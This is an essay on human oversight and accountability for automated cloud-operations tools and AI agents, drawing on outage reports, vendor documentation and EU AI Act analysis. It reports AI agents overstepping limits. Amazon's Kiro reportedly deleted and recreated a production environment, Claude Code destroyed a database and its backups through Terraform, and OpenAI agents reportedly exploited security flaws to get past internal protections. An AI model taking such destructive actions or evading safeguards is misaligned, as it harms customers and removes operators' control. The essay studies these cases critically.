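VMware's Distributed Resource Scheduler, or DRS, balances virtual machines across a company's physical hosts. Broadcom, which owns VMware, says in its *VMware DRS Overview* that DRS checks the load every five minutes. In VMware's documentation for version 7, manual mode only displays recommendations, partial automation places new virtual machines but only recommends moving running ones, and full automation places and moves machines without approval. An optional forecasting feature moves machines before a predicted shortage. Administrators can adjust how large an imbalance must be to trigger a move and set different rules for particular machines.

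Broadcom justifies full automation as the best trade-off between balancing load and avoiding unnecessary moves. Moving a running virtual machine rarely interrupts it, so the sorting above supports making full automation the default. Other products make it hard to choose another mode. The installer for VMware Cloud Foundation 9 will not proceed unless DRS is fully automated, according to Broadcom's *VCF 9.x Deployment Validation Fails With Error*. Automated upgrades of VMware's networking software stall in the other two modes, according to Broadcom's *DRS in enabled and fully automated state in vCenter*.

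The autoscaler's Off mode runs only the recommender, so it makes forecasts without applying them. Initial applies the recommended setting only when a pod first starts. Recreate, the default behaviour, also evicts running pods to change them. Kubernetes has since added two more modes. InPlaceOrRecreate tries to resize a pod without restarting it and evicts it only if that fails, while InPlace never evicts and waits until a resize is possible. An operator who cares more about avoiding interruptions than reducing waste could start with Off and compare the forecasts with actual use.

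In July 2025, Microsoft required approval for every action that Azure SRE Agent, its tool for investigating cloud incidents, took on a customer's behalf. In March 2026, new incident response plans still defaulted to Review mode, in which the agent proposes a change and waits for approval. By May, Microsoft had made Autonomous mode the default for those plans. According to the June documentation, Review is still the agent's general setting, but it applies only where a plan has no mode of its own.

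In the same documentation, Microsoft recommends Review mode for production incidents. An administrator who writes a plan for a live payment service and accepts the default, Autonomous mode, is therefore going against Microsoft's advice. The agent's permissions are a more dependable limit than its mode, because it can run any command in Azure's command-line tool. If it lacks permission for an action, it must ask a person for temporary access, even in Autonomous mode.

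In Review mode, the agent needs approval only for changes to Azure infrastructure. It can send emails and post messages without approval unless the customer adds further controls. The rule depends on the kind of system the action affects, not on how much harm a mistake could do. In Microsoft's example, a restart interrupts a service for 30 to 60 seconds, whereas nobody can recall an email that wrongly tells customers their data is safe.

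Microsoft reports that its own teams' agents have mitigated more than 35,000 incidents and save over 20,000 engineering hours a month. It gives no comparison group and does not separate the actions people approved from those the agents took alone. It advises customers to run the agent in Review for two to four weeks, then switch to Autonomous for the patterns they consistently approve. A pattern that comes up once a day yields 28 cases in four weeks. Even if the agent handles all 28 correctly, its error rate could still be about 10%, which is acceptable for restarting one pod but not for moving a region's traffic.

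### When the automation fails

Tests after an action and limits on its reach depend on the automation itself still working. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an October 2025 outage in which the automation failed. DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. A program called the Planner regularly produces a new plan of which addresses to use. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, independently apply the newest plan, so updates continue if one fails.

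On the night of 19 October, one Enactor ran unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but the check was out of date by the time it reached DynamoDB's main address in Northern Virginia, so it replaced a newer plan with its old one. Another Enactor had just finished applying the newest plan and was deleting plans that were many generations old, including the one the slow Enactor had just put in place. The main address no longer pointed to any servers, and the inconsistent records stopped every Enactor from applying another plan.

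New connections to DynamoDB in the region began failing at 11:48 PM Pacific time. Engineers traced the outage to DNS within 50 minutes but had to repair internal tools before they could continue. They restored the DNS records at 2:25 AM, a repair the automation could not make. The system that manages AWS's physical servers then collapsed under a backlog of work. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers tried several remedies before limiting incoming work and restarting selected machines at 4:14 AM.

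Later that morning, health checks began to fail on load balancers that were working properly, because new servers had entered service before their network connections were ready. Automatic failover responded by removing capacity. At 9:36 AM engineers switched off the failover, which brought the healthy machines back and ended the connection errors. They turned it back on at 2:09 PM. AWS also disabled the DNS automation worldwide while it worked on a fix.

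These programs followed fixed rules, and AWS had designed them for resilience. AWS could hardly manage without them, since services such as DynamoDB maintain hundreds of thousands of DNS records. But the outage shows that a precondition check has to run at the moment of the change. An approval given at 14:10, for example, should not authorise a rollback that starts at 14:40. Deleting old plans was the step that could not be reversed automatically, and the clean-up had no safeguard to stop it deleting the plan in use. AWS now plans to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail, so that a wrong decision does less damage.

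People also need a manual way to restore service that works without the failed system. Some AWS customers could not sign in to the management console until 1:25 AM, and none could open support cases there until 2:40 AM. Customers with copies of their tables in other regions could still use those copies, but updates between regions lagged, so customers who switched over risked working from old data. A team can test its manual path by asking an engineer to restore a service without the usual login, the chat channel or the AI assistant. The team must store the instructions and emergency credentials somewhere that doesn't depend on any of them.

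Papapanagiotou and colleagues say that artificially preserving manual skills is counterproductive when those skills cannot keep up with the growth of the systems. That is reasonable for routine repairs, but the October outage suggests that engineers should still rehearse the few operations that restart the automation itself, even if they need them only once in five years.

### Should an agent answer the page first?

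Tane (2026) argues in *On-Call Is Now Theatre* that the on-call rotation exists because human attention is scarce. Teams set alert thresholds high to avoid waking people for nothing, so they miss early signs such as a service becoming 3% slower. He proposes an agent that examines every such sign, tests several explanations at once and fixes what it can. It should page an engineer only when it meets something new, with the evidence already collected. Anthropic uses an agent in roughly this role for its build and test systems. Tane has a commercial interest in the idea because he is building a product based on it.

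Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, replies that an agent on call is a form of automatic control, and that unexpected behaviour in control systems contributes to the worst failures of complex systems, such as the Boeing 737 MAX accidents. A controller must be complex to handle many different situations, and that complexity makes agents both capable of this work and hard to predict. He gives the example of OpenAI agents that used undisclosed security flaws to get past internal protections and finish their task.

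He expects agents to resolve many incidents, but he worries about those they cannot handle, where an agent tries several repairs, makes matters worse, and only then involves a person. Like the engineer in Bird's 3:47 a.m. example, that person must separate the fault from the effects of the repairs, and may also have to counteract changes the agent is still making.

Tane's plan depends on the agent knowing when a fault is beyond it, and neither he nor Hochstein gives figures for how often agents recognise this. The STRATUS results lend some support to Hochstein, since repeated repairs without undo left most of the faults unsolved. They also weaken the case for allowing the agent one attempt before paging someone, because STRATUS repaired only two of 13 faults at the first attempt. It would be better to page an engineer after the first failure, let the agent keep trying reversible repairs,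 and return the system to its starting state before she takes over, though this would wake people more often than Tane would like.

Tane and Hochstein disagree less about authority than their titles suggest. Tane wants most investigations to end in a proposed code change that an engineer accepts or rejects, and he advises teams to begin with read access. That works for a slow decline in performance that can wait until morning. For an outage at 3 AM, either somebody wakes up to approve the change or the agent acts alone, and Hochstein's objection applies if the agent acts alone.

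Tane also suggests a two-week trial in which the agent posts its findings before any engineer looks, and the team counts how often its engineers reach a conclusion the agent missed. Engineers who read the agent's answer first will tend to agree with it, so the count would understate how much the agent misses. In a fairer trial, they would write down their own diagnosis before reading the agent's.

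### Approving steps, plans and policies

Requiring approval for every command can leave the operator with less control, even though it seems the most cautious arrangement. STRATUS took an average of 46 steps per fault in AIOpsLab, including steps that only read data. At 15 seconds each, approving all of them would add more than 11 minutes to repairs that averaged 13.5 minutes. The operator would also get into the habit of approving commands, as Claude Code users did when they let most of the planted dangerous commands through.

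An engineer also learns little about a plan from a single command. One of Chen and colleagues' repairs reduces a service to zero copies, changes its settings, and then starts three copies again. If she approves the first command and then has doubts about the second, the service is already down, and stopping there leaves her customers worse off. She can judge the repair better if she sees the whole sequence, its expected effects, and how to undo it before it begins. Claude Code's users reject whole plans far more often than single requests.

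Papapanagiotou and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about code. As AI multiplies the amount of code, they expect line-by-line review to cause fatigue and rubber-stamping, so they want engineers to review designs, intentions and policies instead. In operations, a policy might let a tool run up to 30 servers and roll back any release that has reached less than a tenth of users, and require approval for every other change.

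An administrator who decides in advance what a tool may do alone keeps much of her autonomy. She can compare options, look up past incidents, and argue with colleagues about the cost of an outage, all of which are harder during an incident at 3 AM. But she loses the chance to judge each case on its details. A limit of 30 servers that worked in March may not suit the week of a product launch. She also gets less practice at making these decisions, and the engineer on duty may never have seen the reasons for the limits. Giving each policy an expiry date and regularly reviewing the actions taken under it would reduce some of these problems.

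The person on duty also needs to be able to override a policy that someone else wrote. Broadcom's *vCenter server DRS automation level changes to Fully automatic* describes administrators who set DRS to manual and found it fully automated again within a minute or two because a scheduled task kept changing it back. Turning DRS off is a poor substitute because it also erases the rules for sharing resources among groups of virtual machines, as Broadcom's *A specified parameter was not correct* warns. An off switch should take priority over every schedule, show who last changed it, and leave the rest of the configuration unchanged.

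## Who is responsible when an approved change goes wrong?

When a tool makes a harmful change, several people have usually contributed. One chose the tool, another set its permissions, and an operator gave it the task or approved its plan. An AWS outage in December 2025 shows how hard it is to divide responsibility among them, because Amazon and the newspaper that revealed the outage disagree about what went wrong.

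### Two accounts of one outage

The outage affected AWS customers in mainland China who used Cost Explorer, a service that shows them what they are spending. The Financial Times reported it in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarises that report, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to the system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption. AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who used them, and the engineers did not need the second person's approval that AWS would normally require.

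Amazon blames user error, specifically "misconfigured access controls", and denies that AI was the cause. The engineer's account had broader permissions than expected. Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It adds that the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer asked about it. It calls the interruption brief but does not say how long it lasted.

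The newspaper also reported an earlier incident involving another assistant, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

Both accounts of the December outage can be true. The misconfigured role explains why Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why it did. An engineer with the same permissions might have repaired the system in place, or might have deleted it too, since rebuilding from a declared target is a common repair in cloud services. Amazon said it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That is the right comparison, but Amazon published no figures.

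The accounts differ more on who made the decision. In the newspaper's version, the engineers delegated the task to Kiro, which decided on the deletion itself. In Amazon's version, the decision was the user's, because users choose which actions Kiro may take and by default it asks before acting. Amazon has not said whether Kiro asked for approval in this case. If it did and the engineer agreed, the engineer approved the deletion. If the engineer had allowed such commands in advance, the engineer accepted the risk of a deletion without approving this one. The newspaper's sources suggest that nobody approved the deletion itself, since a senior AWS employee said that engineers had let the AI agent resolve an issue "without intervention".

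AWS later made peer review mandatory for production access. Jacobs reports in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* that it also added staff training on AI tools. The Decoder finds these measures hard to reconcile with the claim of simple user error. They are weak evidence against that claim, because a second reviewer also protects against ordinary human mistakes. But they show that AWS saw a fault in its own procedures as well as in one engineer's actions.

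### Other changes that people delegated

Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026, including one that kept shoppers from the checkout for six hours. Amazon says that only one of the incidents it reviewed involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon has not identified which outage this was.

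Amazon nevertheless describes the cause as "unrelated to AI" and says its systems let a user error spread further than it should have. The second claim is reasonable, but the first is hard to accept, because the engineer made a commission error by following the tool's wrong advice. Someone who had opened the old wiki page directly might have made the same mistake, but might also have noticed how old the page was.

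Roytburg, drawing on the Financial Times and CNBC, writes that an internal Amazon document initially named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but that the reference disappeared before staff met to discuss them. According to Fortune (2026), the Financial Times also reported a plan to require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements.

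The best-documented case comes from the person who delegated the change, Alexey Grigorev, who runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering online. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published in his newsletter alexeyondata, he explains how an AI agent, Claude Code, wiped out the infrastructure behind his course platform. The agent ran a command in Terraform, a program that creates and destroys sets of cloud resources from a written description. The command deleted the database and its recovery snapshots, which held two and a half years of records. Grigorev later got the database back.

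Grigorev had wanted a second website to share the platform's infrastructure. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude advised against this, but he thought separate setups were not worth the trouble or cost. He also knew Terraform well and covers it in his own courses, according to Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview published by a company that sells incident-response software. The interview describes a series of small decisions that each sounded reasonable. Neither his expertise nor Claude's good early warning prevented the loss.

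AI may have contributed indirectly to a run of large outages in November 2026. Microsoft's email service was down for nearly a day, and a router fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to more than 12,000 flight cancellations. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reported technical causes and, as of 18 November, no case in which an AI tool had made or recommended the faulty change. However, the US Director of National Intelligence said companies were patching security flaws on a much larger scale than before, and Deutscher connects this with the thousands of flaws that AI models had recently found. If that explanation is right, AI added to the risk by giving administrators more changes to make in less time. An administrator who rushes a patch under those conditions makes the change without any tool's advice but has little say over the pace.

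### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, protecting the technology's reputation, even if they had little control over what happened.

Elish draws on aviation, where Air France Flight 447 is a standard example. In 2009, ice on its speed sensors caused the autopilot to disengage over the Atlantic. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand, did not recognise that the aircraft had stalled, and crashed, killing all 228 people on board. Investigators found that the pilots had not had enough training for this situation. She points out that people are bad at taking over at the last minute in an emergency, so a design that relies on their doing so sets them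 up to fail. *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), a briefing from the EU's data-protection supervisor, adds that the label "pilot error" often hides poor training, badly designed controls and pressure from employers.

The AWS outage partly fits Elish's description. Amazon blamed a user and defended a tool that it also sells to customers. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, considers this the real story. Quinn, who advises companies on their AWS bills, observes that AWS usually describes its failures frankly and briefly, yet Amazon published two rebuttals within three weeks once the press mentioned AI. He complains that Amazon credits AI for successes and blames people for failures. He admits he has not used Kiro at scale, and he does not claim that such tools are unusually dangerous.

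Elish's idea also requires that the person had little control, and the evidence on this is incomplete. If nobody approved the deletion itself, the engineer's control came from choosing to delegate the task. An engineer who knew that the role permitted deletion had a good deal of control over that risk, but one who gave Kiro a minor repair without knowing this had much less. In the second case, whoever configured the role would bear more of the responsibility. Amazon's phrase "user error" covers both cases. However, the company did not name the engineer and it changed its own procedures, whereas in a pure crumple zone the procedures would have stayed the same.

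### The case for holding someone to account

Blaming "the system" can weaken oversight, because fewer people will take the trouble to check a change if nobody expects to answer for it. Adding reviewers can make this worse. Suppose one engineer, working alone, catches 60% of harmful changes. Her company adds a second reviewer, they begin to rely on each other, and each now catches only 35%. Together they would catch 1 − 0.65², or about 58%, slightly fewer than she caught alone, and spend twice as much time in total. This assumes that their misses are independent. If they tend to miss the same changes, they would catch even fewer.

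There is also experimental evidence that accountability can reduce people's errors with automated aids. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000, as cited in Laux and Ruschemeier's 2025 legal analysis, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*), participants made fewer errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

A company can hold people accountable for the wrong thing. An engineer who has to justify every departure from the tool's advice, but never has to justify agreeing with it, is accountable for obeying the tool. She will probably follow its advice more often, including when it is wrong.

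The TechDispatch warns against the opposite error, which is blaming the controller who missed a critical alert. It recommends asking why the system produced so many alerts and why the procedures did not help, instead of why the controller failed to stop the accident. Blame discourages people from reporting mistakes, so the organisation cannot learn from them. We think both arguments are right, and companies can act on both by expecting each person to explain what they decided and why, without treating the last person to approve the change as the cause.

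### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Its rules on human oversight apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

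Most of the tools that operators use probably fall outside these rules. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, which covers cloud services and data centres. But under Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, a component counts only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure, or people's health and safety and their property, and the infrastructure can function without it. One example is a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. The recital also excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity.

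An AI system that detects overheating and shuts down equipment before it catches fire could therefore count as high-risk. An autoscaler or a rollback agent probably would not, because it keeps a service running rather than protecting the building or the people in it. The cybersecurity exclusion would probably cover Microsoft's phishing agent. Cost Explorer would be outside the rules under any interpretation, since it is a billing tool and the outage was in China.

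Nobody has tested these boundaries, because the high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

### Can anyone enforce awareness of a bias?

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision in EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias. They doubt that the right party has the duty to make people aware of it. Article 14 puts that duty on the provider alone, and Article 26 doesn't mention the bias. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls the workload, the time available, the training and the working environment, all of which can cause automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read the two articles together,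 so that deployers must also act on the causes they control.

Another danger is that providers will try to meet the duty by displaying a notice on the approval screen, such as "be careful, people tend to over-rely on AI." This might satisfy a literal reading, but Laux and Ruschemeier reject that reading because the Act requires oversight to be effective, so a provider should have to check whether its measures work. The nurse experiment also casts doubt on whether such a reminder would help.

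Proving a violation would also be difficult, since awareness is a state of mind and one bad decision rarely shows bias. An engineer who approved a harmful rollback may have relied too much on the tool, or weighed the evidence properly and been unlucky. Researchers detect the bias by comparing many decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine records such as decision timestamps. For instance, 40 approvals in ten minutes leave 15 seconds for each, which suggests that nobody read them closely.

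Planted-error tests would give courts much better evidence, but a company that runs them also creates a record that others could use against it. Unless the law gives companies credit for testing, some will choose not to do it.

Laux and Ruschemeier also note that the Act warns only against trusting a tool too much. They read this as a possible choice in favour of human autonomy, with lawmakers more willing to tolerate people wrongly rejecting good advice than wrongly following bad advice. Providers may then design screens that encourage rejection, while deployers bear the consequences of the resulting mistakes. Those consequences grow as tools improve, because more of the recommendations a reviewer can reject are correct.

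They suggest that the technical standards that will support the Act should refer to current research on automation bias. They consider testing each oversight arrangement a possible gold standard, but because of the cost, they doubt that regulators will demand it everywhere. Testing may be cheaper than they assume in operations centres, since every approval already goes through software that can insert test cases.

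### Do oversight rules excuse bad tools?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, makes a more basic objection. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examines 41 such policies and argues that the evidence suggests people cannot do the job these policies give them, because they struggle to tell good advice from bad. He concludes that the policies make it acceptable to use faulty algorithms without fixing them, and let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility by pointing to the person in the loop.

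Green would put the burden of proof on the institution. An agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for a particular decision, and that the form of oversight it proposes works in practice. The public or its representatives would then review that case before the agency could proceed.

The TechDispatch raises much the same concern. It warns that organisations may use human oversight to justify releasing a defective system, and may skip thorough testing because they expect people to catch the errors. But it concludes that oversight is worth keeping as one safeguard among several if organisations create the conditions it needs. It recommends outside audits and reviews of samples, and enough time for each decision.

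One reply to Green is that imperfect oversight can still prevent a lot of harm. Bono's analysts caught more than half of the wrongly cleared emails, though they missed many. Green could accept this, because his complaint is about policies that assume oversight works without testing it. Bono's trial is the kind of test he wants, and it showed that the analysts' review made some verdicts less accurate overall.

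A second reply is that Green writes about government decisions, on matters such as benefits or bail, where an official may never find out that a decision was wrong. Operators often learn within minutes whether a repair has worked, and they can undo many changes. Human oversight should therefore be easier to test and improve in operations centres than in welfare offices. This reply is weaker for changes that nobody can undo and for harms that the usual graphs don't show, such as a rollback that reopens a security hole.

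Institutional review can also become a formality. Under AWS's peer review requirement, the institution, and not just one engineer, must check a change, but a colleague who approves every request adds little protection. Under Green's approach, AWS would have to show how many harmful changes peer review catches, a figure Amazon has not published.

### When an operator can fairly be held responsible

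Being in the loop does not make a person responsible for everything that follows. Four conditions seem necessary before a company can fairly hold an operator responsible for approving a harmful change.

The operator needs to know what the change would do, what the tool is allowed to modify, and roughly how often the tool is wrong. The operator also needs enough recent practice to judge the tool's advice, and automation can reduce that practice.

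The operator needs time to check each change before approving it. When the approval queue leaves her only seconds for each one, whoever arranged the work that way shares responsibility for what she misses.

The operator needs the authority to refuse a change and another way to deal with the problem. Someone who can reject a rollback but cannot restore the service manually has little choice but to approve it.

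Finally, refusing must not bring a penalty. The TechDispatch describes a Polish system, used from 2014 to 2019, that sorted unemployed people into three groups to decide how much help they would get. Advisers could formally override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. A less open penalty, such as a monthly list of programs that exceed the autoscaler's recommendations, could also discourage overrides.

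The table applies these conditions to the three cases.

| Condition | Cost Explorer engineer | Amazon retail engineer | Grigorev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Permissions were broader than expected; whether the engineer knew this is unknown | Advice came from an outdated wiki; whether that was visible is unknown | Taught Terraform and had advice against sharing the setup |
| Time | Unknown | Unknown | Set his own pace |
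| Authority to refuse | Probably, since users control what Kiro may do | Probably | Yes, as the owner |
| No penalty for refusing | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, he had no manager to fear |

Only Grigorev clearly meets all four conditions. The last row is unclear for the Amazon engineers because, according to Jacobs, the company reportedly wants 80% of its developers to use AI coding tools at least once a week. Such a target doesn't penalize rejecting a particular suggestion, but it may make people reluctant to be seen working without the tool. A company that attributes an outage to user error should be able to fill in the unknown cells, at least for its own investigators.

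When a condition for holding the engineer responsible is missing, responsibility should move to whoever could have met it. If her role let her approve changes she didn't know enough to judge, whoever granted or reviewed her permissions should be responsible. If the tool didn't show that a rollback would remove a security patch, the vendor or the team that configured the display should be responsible. If a tool acts alone within preset limits, whoever set those limits should answer for the actions they allow, and the engineer on duty should answer for how she handled the exceptions that reached her.

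The operator may still bear part of the responsibility. An engineer who approves a change she does not understand, when she could safely wait ten minutes for a colleague, has chosen to take a risk. The same approval during a severe outage, with no colleague awake, deserves a milder judgement. In either case, she should give an honest account of what she saw and did, and she is more likely to do so if she doesn't expect to be punished for it.

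Hindsight makes it harder to judge who is responsible, because a harmful change looks obviously harmful afterwards. Investigators can reduce this problem by showing the same approval screen to several engineers who do not know the outcome. These engineers get the same time limit, and the request is mixed in with ordinary ones so that they do not guess which one caused trouble. If most of them also approve the change, disciplining the engineer who originally approved it will not prevent the next outage. If most of them reject it, the company has a fair reason to ask what she overlooked.
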